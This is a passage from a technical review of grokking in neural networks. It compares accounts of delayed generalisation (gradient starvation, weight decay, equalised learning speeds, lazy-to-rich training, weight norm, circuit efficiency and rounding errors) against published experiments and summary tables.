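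Weight decay delays or prevents generalisation here. At λ = 0.0001, the core weight tends to 0.9, and test accuracy still ends at 99.9% but takes about a third longer to reach 95%. At λ = 0.001, the core weight tends to about zero, and the network never generalises. Test accuracy reaches 95% only if λ is below about 0.00017.

Gning and Dohmatob simulated this case with several amounts of weight decay. When test accuracy reached 95%, it did so close to the predicted time, but with weight decay λ = 0.001 it never reached 95%. With a core feature ten times stronger, it reached 95% at every weight decay they show. They also varied the initial core weight, θ₀, and the delay grew with the logarithm of 1/θ₀, as their theory predicts. In the worked case, making θ₀ ten times smaller adds about 1,150 units to the delay.

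These simulations confirm that grokking does not require weight decay, as the million-step division run had suggested. When d is below n, weight decay in this model can only lengthen the delay or prevent generalisation.

Generalisation takes longer still when d is almost as large as n. With 395 nuisance features and 400 examples, the nuisance weights settle more slowly, and at values so large that the core weight must reach about 0.94 before test accuracy is 95%. A network could then have learned most of the core feature and still appear not to have generalised.

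### When a delay becomes permanent

In this model, the number of examples determines whether the core feature is late or never learned. The table keeps the 360 nuisance features, the core strength of 0.01 and the initial core weight of 0.1, without weight decay:

| Examples | q | Time to 95% test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | never |
| 380 | 0.05 | 3,900 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 1,900 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 570 |
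| 800 | 0.55 | 240 |

Removing 5% of 400 examples doubles the delay. Power and colleagues found transformers similarly sensitive to the amount of data. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports that real networks also need a critical amount of data, that those trained on less generalise only partly, and that fine-tuning a network on less can undo generalisation it has already achieved.

The model also suggests how weight decay can help real networks. When d exceeds n, weight decay prevents the nuisance features from fitting the labels exactly. For small λ, the formulas of Gning and Dohmatob then give q ≈ λn/(d − n), so some error remains to drive the core feature. The final core weight becomes

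θ* ≈ 1 − (d − n)/(εn)

This is positive only if ε is larger than (d − n)/n. With 400 examples and 500 nuisance features, the core feature needs a strength above 0.25. Above that threshold, the core weight grows at a rate proportional to λ, so more weight decay shortens the delay. A weaker core feature is lost with or without weight decay. Weight decay can therefore make grokking possible in one network and prevent it in another.

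Cross-entropy makes starvation less absolute, because the residuals never reach zero. But the time needed can still be enormous. Suppose the same model is trained with cross-entropy and no weight decay, and d is much larger than n. Once the nuisance features have fitted the training set, the average residual is roughly n/(dτ). Putting this in place of h in the equation for the core weight gives growth in proportion to

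τ^(2εn/d)

If there are ten times as many nuisance features as examples, and the core feature is as strong as each nuisance feature (ε = 1), the core weight grows as τ^0.2, so training time must increase 100,000-fold for the weight to grow tenfold. For a core feature a hundred times weaker, the delay would be permanent in practice.

### Equalising the learning speeds

If unequal speeds cause the delay, speeding up the slow directions should shorten it. Davies and colleagues cited one such result, in which a higher learning rate for the part of the network that represents the inputs made a small model generalise sooner. Later methods apply the idea to whole networks.

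Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, change the gradient of each layer separately. Such a gradient is a matrix G, with one entry for each weight, and it has a singular value decomposition G = USVᵀ. The diagonal entries of S say how strongly the step pushes in each direction. In a two-layer network learning addition modulo 97, the largest was much bigger than the smallest throughout training. Egalitarian gradient descent replaces G with

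(GGᵀ)^(−1/2) G = UVᵀ

which keeps the directions but makes all their sizes equal to 1.

The theory uses a linear classifier with two inputs. The strong input determines the label, and the weak one, of strength s, should get no weight. If the weak input starts with a large weight, plain gradient descent with learning rate η fits the training set quickly but needs on the order of 1/(ηs²) steps to do well on the test set. Equalising the speeds at which the two weights are learned removes the dependence on s.

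The delay in this example has a different cause from the delay in Gning and Dohmatob's model. The classifier learns the core feature at once, but takes a long time to unlearn an arbitrary initial weight on a weak nuisance feature. A slow direction can therefore delay generalisation whether the model has to learn or unlearn something in that direction.

*Grokfast*, an earlier method by Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), looks at how the gradient changes over time. They suggest that the quickly fluctuating part of the gradient causes overfitting, and that the slowly varying part leads to generalisation. Their method amplifies the slowly varying part by adding a multiple of the average over recent steps:

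new gradient = g(t) + k · (average of the last m gradients)

A two-layer transformer learning multiplication modulo 97 normally took 39,890 steps to reach 95% validation accuracy. Using the method with k = 5 and m = 100, it took 2,940 steps, 13.6 times faster. Switching the method on only after step 500, when the network had fitted its training set, reduced this to 1,920. Using it throughout with a small amount of weight decay made the network reach 95% 50 times faster than normal. These settings came from a search on the same task.

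Training with only the averaged gradient was slower and unstable, and did not converge in the time allowed. A version that stores a running average instead of the last hundred gradients also shortened the delay on handwritten digits by a factor of 22, and sped up generalisation on film reviews and molecules. For these tasks, Lee and colleagues used settings already known to cause grokking, such as unusually large initial weights.

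Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob measured how long their own method took, and compared it with Grokfast on two tasks. In the parity tasks, the label depends on whether the number of ones among a few hidden bits is odd or even. The table gives epochs or steps to 95% test accuracy, or 85% for the digits:

| Task | Standard optimiser | Egalitarian | Grokfast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 97, two-layer network | 5,392 | 116 | |
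| Multiplication modulo 97, two-layer network | 5,715 | 107 | |
| Parity of 2 bits out of 400 | 7,873 | 109 | |
| Parity of 3 bits out of 100 | 1,784 | 115 | |
| Parity of 4 bits out of 50 | 5,273 | 254 | |
| Handwritten digits, three-layer network | 43,100 | 700 | 1,800 |
| Multiplication modulo 97, transformer | 55,780 | 1,170 | 910 |

The decomposition makes each step take longer, so the speedup is smaller in computing time than in epochs. On addition modulo 97, it was about 14-fold in computing time and 46-fold in epochs. On the transformer, the exact method was very unstable. An approximate decomposition that uses only the main directions was steadier and took 980 steps.

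### Do equal speeds explain the gain?

The speed-ups are large, but they don't prove that unequal speeds caused the delay. Egalitarian gradient descent makes every singular value of the gradient equal to 1, which also holds the overall size of the step constant. Once a network has fitted its training set, its gradient is small in every direction, and the method enlarges it in all of them. This would help a starved feature even if every direction had the same speed.

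Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob also tried rescaling each column of the gradient to length 1, which restores the size of the step but only partly equalises the directions. On addition modulo 97, this took 328 epochs, a sixteenth as many as the standard optimiser, but on the parity of four bits it never reached 95%. Rescaling the gradient to a fixed total size, without changing the relative sizes of its directions, would separate the effect of step size from the effect of equalising the directions.

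Muon allows a cleaner comparison. It equalises directions in nearly the same way, and AdamW, the usual alternative, already keeps updates from shrinking with the gradient. *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (2025) reported that networks generalise in fewer epochs with Muon than with AdamW. *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* (Wang, 2026) tested the optimiser's components separately, using a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97. With only equalisation, the network reached 95% accuracy after an average of 1,744 training steps, compared with 2,372 for AdamW. Without equalisation, it took 3,088 steps, and results varied widely between runs.

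Equalising directions therefore matters, but in this experiment it saved only about a quarter of the steps. The advantage also depended on the task, since on subtraction the equalising version took more steps than AdamW (6,230 versus 5,850).

The result can also depend on whether generalising means first reaching a given accuracy or staying above it. Wang tested a version of the optimiser that uses less compute and equalises the directions only roughly. It first reached 95% accuracy after 1,395 steps, compared with 1,750 for the full optimiser. But in six of eight runs its accuracy then collapsed, sometimes below 40%, and it did not stay above 95% until step 3,800 on average. The full optimiser stayed above 95% once it got there.

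Equalising speeds accelerates learning in every weak direction, including those useful only for memorising, so it does not favour core features over nuisance features. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob, for example, trained networks on CIFAR-10 and shuffled all the labels during training, which forced the networks to fit the new labels from scratch. Adding their method to standard optimisers made training accuracy recover faster. This is useful when the data changes, but it does not show faster generalisation, because shuffled labels can only be memorised.

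Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, found a more direct cost. They used the Levenberg–Marquardt method, which rescales each step by an estimate of the curvature of the loss. In a linearised network with squared error, the learning speed of a feature of strength s changes from s² to

s²/(s² + κ)

where κ is a constant that keeps the steps stable. For strengths of 1 and 0.15, setting κ to 0.0225 cuts the ratio between the two speeds from about 44 to about 2.

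Equalising learning speeds shortened the delay on modular addition, polynomial regression and handwritten digits, but final accuracy on the digits was lower than with AdamW. On a transformer learning modular arithmetic, a related method raised validation accuracy sooner than Adam did. However, its accuracy levelled off at 45%, while Adam reached 100%. Switching to Adam or AdamW partway through training restored full accuracy. Jiang and colleagues conclude that equal speeds help only while the network behaves almost like a linear model, and that it needs ordinary gradient steps to get past this stage.

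Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob did not report such a loss, perhaps partly because they usually switch their method off once validation accuracy is high enough. Grokfast also does more than speed up the same training path. Under plain gradient descent, adding five times the average would multiply a steady gradient by six, less than the 13.6-fold speed-up. The network trained with Grokfast also ended about 16 times closer to its initial weights than the ordinary one. It had found a different solution, so the shorter delay does not show how fast the ordinary network learns the features it eventually uses.

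### Networks that must discover the feature

In Gning and Dohmatob's model, the core feature is one of the inputs, and training only has to increase its weight. By contrast, a network that learns division modulo 97 must first construct a useful feature from combinations of symbols. They left this step out deliberately, and name the parity task as the natural next case.

The transformer in the Grokfast experiments has about 423,000 weights, while the full multiplication table modulo 97 has only 9,409 entries. A linearised version of this network would have far more directions than examples. In the toy model, nuisance features then fit everything and a weak core feature is never learned. Yet transformers of this kind do generalise, even without weight decay. They are trained with cross-entropy, which leaves a small residual, but their features also change during training, unlike those of the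 toy model or a linearised network.

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) includes this step in its theory and gives a less pessimistic picture of the gradient. The output layer first fits the labels using the hidden layer's random features. Meanwhile, the gradient reaching the hidden layer begins to carry information about the label, and each hidden unit starts to learn a feature independently. Once the network has learned some of the features, the gradient shifts towards the ones it still lacks, which is nearly the opposite of starvation. The number of training examples determines whether the learned features are stable, so a shortage of data can still make the failure permanent.

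Giving a network some of the features in advance is one way to measure how much of the delay comes from discovering them. *When Data Falls Short* lists a method like this among those that speed up grokking. A stronger network starts with the embeddings learned by a weaker one. If the delay came only from increasing the weight of a feature already available, better embeddings would help only by giving that feature a larger initial weight. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, the time saved would then grow with the logarithm of that initial weight. If much more time were saved, it would mean that the network normally spends most of the delay constructing the feature.

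## Which other mechanisms delay generalisation, and how do they compare?

If a network has to construct a useful feature during training, the strengths of its initial features cannot fully explain a delay in generalisation. Other theories of grokking attribute the delay to internal features that change late, to large weights, to the inefficiency of memorising, or to outputs that grow until they cause rounding errors. These theories overlap, and many of the experiments support more than one.

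### From fixed to changing features

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) argue in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that a network groks when it first fits its training data with nearly fixed internal features and learns new features only later. Researchers call the first stage lazy, when the network behaves like its linearised version, and the second stage rich.

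In their main example, each input x has D independent Gaussian coordinates, and the label depends on one hidden direction β through y = ½(β·x)². A two-layer network learns this by plain gradient descent with squared error and no weight decay. Each hidden unit has a weight vector w_i and turns w_i·x = h into h + (ε/2)h². Training changes only these vectors, and the output is

ŷ = A [ w̄·x + (ε/2) xᵀMx ]

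Here w̄ is the average of the vectors w_i, M is the average of the matrices w_i w_iᵀ, and A sets the scale of the outputs. A perfect solution has w̄ = 0 and M proportional to ββᵀ, so the network responds only to the hidden direction. At the start, M is close to the identity matrix, so the network responds about equally to every direction. Regression on these initial features would need about D²/(2ε) examples to generalise, whereas a network that can turn its units towards β needs on the order of D. With D = 100 and ε = 0.5, that is about 10,000 examples compared with on the order of 100. Kumar and colleagues expected grokking between these limits and found it there. Test loss first rose because the network was using the linear term w̄·x, which is useless on new data. It fell after one or two thousand epochs, when the units began to align with β.

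Varying a network's output scale A tests whether slow features alone explain the delay. Kumar and colleagues divided the learning rate by A² whenever they multiplied the outputs by A. In a linearised network these changes cancel, so the network learns each feature at the same speed for every A. The delay grew with A and disappeared when A was small, whereas it would have stayed the same if fixed features of unequal strength were the whole explanation. With a large A, tiny weight changes can fit the training data, so the internal features hardly change. Varying the output scale also removed or lengthened the delay on handwritten digits and in a one-layer transformer learning modular addition.

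The initial features also matter. A smaller ε made the delay longer but the final test loss lower, because the network's initial features were no longer enough. In another experiment, the labels came from a single direction of the initial linearised network. The network generalised immediately when this was the strongest direction, late when it was the 70th strongest, and never when it was the 100th.

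The theory does not predict how long the delay will be. It is also compatible with gradient starvation, since the better the initial features fit the training data, the less gradient remains to change them.

### Large weights that shrink slowly

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute the delay to the weight norm, the length of the vector of all the weights. For each norm, they looked for the weights with the lowest training loss. On small data sets, the training loss fell as the norm grew and then stayed near zero, giving an L-shaped curve. The test loss was U-shaped, with its minimum at some norm w_c. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data without getting near w_c. The loss gradient then nearly vanishes, and weight decay shrinks the norm from its initial value w₀ by a factor of (1 − ηλ) per step. Reaching w_c takes about

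log(w₀/w_c) / (ηλ) steps

By contrast, a slow feature of strength s takes about 1/(ηs²) steps to learn, and in the simplest case this time does not depend on weight decay.

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on a small network trained to imitate another network from 100 examples. With initial weights twice the usual size, the time to fit the examples did not depend on weight decay, but the time to generalise was inversely proportional to it, and without weight decay the network never generalised. With initial weights half the usual size, it always generalised quickly. Large initial weights and small training sets also produced delays on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules.

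Networks trained on arithmetic tasks show grokking even without enlarged initial weights. Liu and colleagues suggest that ordinary initial weights are already too large for these tasks. If a network represents the p numbers poorly, its later layers have to fit on the order of p² separate cases. A good representation reduces this to the order of p, and fitting fewer cases requires smaller weights. Holding the weight norm at a small constant value almost removed the delay on one such task.

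Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, turned this idea into a more precise formula and tested it in 293 runs, mostly with one-layer transformers on modular arithmetic. Up to a constant factor,

delay = (1/(ηλ)) · log(V_fit / V_gen)

where V_fit is the squared weight norm when the network has fitted its training set, and V_gen is the squared norm once it has generalised. Straight lines fitted to the time to generalise explained 97% of its variation with 1/λ and 92% with 1/η.

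The scaling was less exact than these figures make it look. When λ fell from 1 to 0.1, the delay became about twelve times as long, whereas the formula gives 8.5 with the measured norms. The total time to generalise, which includes fitting the training set, rose only sixfold, to 12,700 steps. The formula fits the learning rate results less well. If the norms had stayed the same, cutting η from 0.002 to 0.0001 should have made the delay 20 times as long, but it became about 120 times as long, rising from 840 steps to 100,350. The fitted line also gives negative times at the two highest learning rates. The scaling in 1/λ holds only in a middle range. At λ = 0.01 and below, no network generalised within 15,000 steps, and at λ = 5 none generalised at all.

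The theory assumes that the loss gradient is zero once the network has fitted its training data, so that only weight decay moves the weights. The measurements suggest otherwise. At η = 0.001 and λ = 1, weight decay alone would shrink the squared norm by about 0.2% per step, but the fitted rate was 0.14%, so the loss gradient was apparently still resisting the shrinkage. (Truong and colleagues compare this rate with 0.1% and conclude that AdamW speeds up the shrinkage, but 0.1% is the rate for the norm itself, not for its square.)

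Networks can grok without a falling weight norm. Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 without weight decay, and its norm rose while it grokked. Truong and colleagues prove that the norm must be higher before generalisation than after it, but only for training with weight decay and under their other assumptions.

A delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) does not identify the mechanism either. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives the same scaling from a linear model with directions that the training data leaves unconstrained. Initial weights in these directions affect predictions on new inputs but not on training examples, so only weight decay can remove them, and the delay is the time this takes. In Gning and Dohmatob's core-and-nuisance model, the network instead has to learn a core feature, and weight decay also sets the speed of that learning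 when there are more nuisance features than examples.

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) combines weight decay with the transition from lazy to rich training. In a linearised network, weight decay leaves part of the labels unfitted, especially along weak directions. According to the theory, this remaining error drives the network to learn new features on a time scale set by 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. Networks trained on modular addition at 84 × 90 combinations of the two followed the predicted scaling. In this theory, weight decay counteracts starvation because it maintains a gradient where the initial features are weak.

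### Circuits of unequal efficiency

The three-pattern model of Davies and colleagues does not explain why the network eventually comes to rely on the general pattern. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose a reason in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They use "circuit" for any internal mechanism that turns inputs into outputs, and call a circuit efficient if it produces large outputs with a small weight norm. When a memorising circuit and a general one both fit the training data, weight decay favours the more efficient of the two. Memorising gets less efficient as the training set grows, because the network has to store every new example. A general circuit already handles new examples, so its efficiency stays the same. The general circuit is therefore more efficient once the training set exceeds some critical size.

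Varma and colleagues illustrated this with two fixed lookup tables, one general and one memorising, each multiplied by a trained weight. Test loss fell long after training loss when the general table was more efficient but slower to learn, and never fell when the general table was less efficient. The delay vanished when the network learned both tables at the same speed. Unequal learning speeds are therefore part of this theory, although Varma and colleagues leave open why general circuits are slower to learn.

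They also measured efficiency in one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. To get networks that could only memorise, they trained on random labels. As the number of examples grew, these networks needed a larger norm to produce the same outputs, while the norm of networks with the general circuit did not depend on that number.

Varma and colleagues' most distinctive prediction is that a network that has already generalised will return to memorising if its training set shrinks below the critical size. If learning speed were all that mattered, the network would keep its general feature, because the feature still fits the remaining examples. They trained networks on the full addition table and then on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero. This size was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried, as the theory predicts,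 because the strength does not affect which circuit is more efficient. When they trained new networks near the critical size, at least 6 of 200 runs rose late to only middling accuracy, such as 83%.

The collapse is strong evidence that learning speed alone does not determine the result, but it can happen without separate circuits. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, weak weight decay also removes a learned core feature when there are too few examples, and the number of examples needed to keep it does not depend on λ.

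Varma and colleagues regard their theory's dependence on weight decay as its biggest limitation, since grokking can occur without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent has a similar bias towards efficient circuits. One example would be its drift towards the max-margin solution under cross-entropy loss.

### Growing outputs and rounding errors

Once a network has fitted its training set, it can reduce the cross-entropy further by scaling up all its outputs by the same factor, which increases its confidence without changing any answer. In a network with L layers and no bias terms, multiplying the weights by c multiplies the outputs by c^L, so the network can do this by lengthening its weight vector. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that after fitting, the training steps pointed largely along the weight vector, with a cosine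 similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layer. They argue that this scaling delays generalisation and can then prevent it altogether, because once the margins are large enough, rounding sets the correct-class gradient to zero.

To test the effect of rounding, they trained networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay and calculated the loss at 16-, 32- or 64-bit precision. With 60% or 70% of the addition table used for training, test accuracy began to rise but stopped when rounding errors set in, which happened earlier at lower precision. With 40%, rounding errors set in before test accuracy improved at all, even at 64 bits. Deliberately setting the correct-class gradient to zero stopped generalisation in much the same way.

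Starvation and rounding both affect examples that the network already classifies well. Under starvation the residual is tiny but positive, so the network could in principle still learn a weak feature with more training. Rounding makes the correct-class gradient exactly zero, and more training at the same precision cannot restore the lost information. Higher precision should therefore help with rounding but not with starvation. The comparison of precisions is good evidence that rounding can stop learning in these networks.

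Prieto and colleagues' two remedies are less decisive. StableMax replaces the exponential function in the calculation of probabilities with

s(x) = x + 1 for x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) for x < 0

Networks trained with StableMax on 40% of the data grokked addition and multiplication without weight decay, while their weight norms rose. But StableMax also makes residuals shrink more slowly. If a network gives outputs of 5 and −5 to two classes, the slope of the loss as they move apart is about 0.009 with StableMax and 0.00009 with the usual exponential. Rounding is not yet a problem at that margin, so StableMax would also relieve gradient starvation.

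The other remedy, which *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* calls ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient that points along the current weights θ:

∇L − [(θ·∇L)/(θ·θ)] θ

A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without first overfitting. This supports the claim that growing outputs cause the delay. Growing outputs also shrink the residuals, so they could cause the delay through gradient starvation even in exact arithmetic.

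Prieto and colleagues also removed the delay by making memorisation harder. They represented each number as a random 14-bit string instead of giving it its own input coordinate, and training and test accuracy then rose together. This fits the core-and-nuisance model too, since fewer inputs leave fewer nuisance features.

Rounding in the cross-entropy cannot explain the delays that Kumar and colleagues found with squared error. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) separates underflow, in which a number is too small for the computer to represent, from absorption, in which a small number is lost when added to a much larger one.

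### Measuring the representation and the final layer separately

Chou and colleagues tested the idea that a network groks because its final layer adapts faster than its internal representation. They took four kinds of measurement during training.

The first measurement is the critical dimension. When the representations of each class's examples are projected onto random subspaces, this is roughly the smallest number of dimensions in which a linear boundary still separates the classes at least half the time. A lower value means that many different final layers could separate the classes. The second group of measurements describes the geometry underlying this number, including the radius and dimension of each class's cloud of points and how the clouds are oriented relative to one another. The third is a linear probe, a new final layer trained on the frozen representation with strong weight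 decay. If the probe is more accurate than the network, the network's own final layer is using the representation badly. The fourth, alignment, measures how closely the similarity between two examples' representations matches whether they share a label. Higher alignment generally means that a new final layer would learn faster at first.

Chou and colleagues trained fully connected networks and transformers on modular addition, compositions of permutations and sparse parity. In every combination of network and task, the critical dimension fell gradually. About 20–80% of the total fall on training inputs, and 5–50% on test inputs, happened before test accuracy began to rise. The two kinds of network changed the relative orientation of the classes in opposite ways, which suggests that they solved the tasks differently.

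These results weaken a strict version of the lazy-to-rich theory, in which the representation stays fixed until the jump. They support the claim that the network learns a slow feature throughout training. They don't show whether starvation slows that learning, because the percentages include progress made before the network fitted its training set, when residuals were still large. A test for starvation would have to compare the rate of improvement just before and just after fitting.

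Before the jump, alignment was higher for training inputs than for test inputs, and this gap closed as the network generalised. The gap was much smaller in comparison runs without grokking, although most of these runs also differed in output scale, learning rate or amount of data. Chou and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that the final layer was biased towards the training set, but they calculate alignment from the representation and the labels, without the final layer's weights. The gap therefore shows directly that the representation was better organised for training inputs, but it is only indirect evidence that the final layer was biased.

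Chou and colleagues found a different pattern on handwritten digits when they repeated the experiment from *Omnigrok* with 1,000 images and initial weights six times the usual size. Before the late rise in test accuracy, the probe became less accurate and the critical dimension rose, so the representation was getting worse. The gap between training and test accuracy was also much larger for the network than for the probe, and final test accuracy was only about 80%. With ordinary initial weights and 10,000 images, both the delay and the warning signs disappeared. They therefore regard the original delay as an artefact of the training setup. This is a reason not to treat delays produced by enlarged weights as evidence about grokking in arithmetic.

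Their double-descent experiment used a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs without weight decay, with wrong labels on 0%, 10% or 20% of the training images. Double descent appeared only with wrong labels, and the dip in test accuracy was deeper at 20% than at 10%. While test accuracy was falling, the critical dimension rose, alignment fell and probe accuracy levelled off. The probe was more accurate than the network on both training and test images when scored against the clean labels. So the representation was deteriorating, and the final layer was not fully using what remained. The finding about the final layer agrees with Stephenson and Lee's experiment, in which recalculating that layer removed double descent.

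This deterioration, like the temporary rise in bias that Heckel and Yilmaz measured, does not fit the simplest account based on learning speeds. During the recovery, the representation became more aligned with the noisy labels than with the clean ones, which would be unexpected if the main change were a newly learned core feature. The experiment therefore weakens the slow-feature explanation of the second fall, but Chou and colleagues do not explain why test accuracy recovers while the noisy labels gain influence.

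### Supplying the missing structure

If a network groks late because it is slow to form the right representation, supplying some of that representation's structure should make it grok sooner. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, tested this on a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 97 from 30% of the table. An extra loss pulled together the representations of examples in the same group. Depending on the run, a group contained pairs with the same sum, pairs with the same difference, or random pairs. In a further control, Howe left out the extra loss and rescaled the weights at every step to match the norm in one of the same-sum runs. Each run lasted up to 50,000 epochs.

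| Condition | Runs that generalised | Fastest run, epochs |
|---|---|---|
| No extra loss | 10 of 10 | 5,500 |
| Same sum | 22 of 30 | 2,000 |
| Same difference | 14 of 15 | 12,950 |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 | |
| Matched norm only | 0 of 15 | |

Grouping by difference is wrong for addition, but it requires similar periodic features of the input numbers. Howe concludes that the delay is the time needed to form these features. The speed results support this only weakly. At its highest strength, the same-sum loss cut the median time to 0.80 times that of the matching ordinary run, but at lower strengths it increased the time. Generalisation was also less reliable with this loss than with ordinary training. Random groups may have failed because the extra loss kept forcing the network to memorise them.

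The controls distinguish the theories better. The same-sum networks had weight norms two to three times the usual size, and many still generalised, whereas networks with matched norms and no extra loss never did. A large norm alone therefore doesn't explain failure. In the matched networks, outputs grew to about 10,000 and confidence exceeded 99%, as the numerical account predicts. With random groups, confidence stayed at about 60–70%, which left plenty of gradient, but no network generalised, so preserving the gradient is not enough to produce generalisation.

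The most effective intervention was holding down the weight norm during ordinary training, which made networks generalise a median of 8.6 times sooner without supplying any structure. This fits the weight-norm theory, but a smaller norm also limits the outputs, which should reduce both gradient starvation and rounding errors.

### The accounts side by side

The table lists what each account implies and the main evidence, where there is any. "Open" means the account makes no clear prediction. For evidence of progress before the jump, Varma and colleagues rely on earlier work by Nanda and colleagues, who found that the general circuit for modular addition grows smoothly during the plateau.

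| Account | Weight decay | Label noise | Equalised speeds | Progress before the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow features | Can shorten, lengthen or prevent the delay | Makes fast features overfit, so test error rises | Should shorten the delay, and did on most tasks | Gradual, as Chou and colleagues found |
| Gradient starvation | Can preserve gradient for weak features | Keeps residuals large until the network fits the wrong labels | Should help if small gradients also grow | Slowed after fitting; not yet measured |
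| Lazy to rich (Kumar and colleagues) | Not needed | Open | Open | Little on a strict reading, contrary to Chou and colleagues |
| Shrinking weights (Liu and colleagues) | Sets the delay, roughly as 1/(ηλ) | Open | Open | Weight norm falls, though not in every case of grokking |
| Circuit efficiency (Varma and colleagues) | Needed, unless another bias replaces it | Random labels leave only memorising | Removed the delay in a simulation | General circuit grows during the plateau |
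| Growing outputs and rounding (Prieto and colleagues) | Limits the outputs; not needed with StableMax | Open | Open | Possible until rounding stops it |
| Fast final layer, slow representation (Chou and colleagues) | Not tested separately | Degrades the representation and misaligns the final layer | Should help if the representation catches up | 5–50% of the improvement on test inputs |
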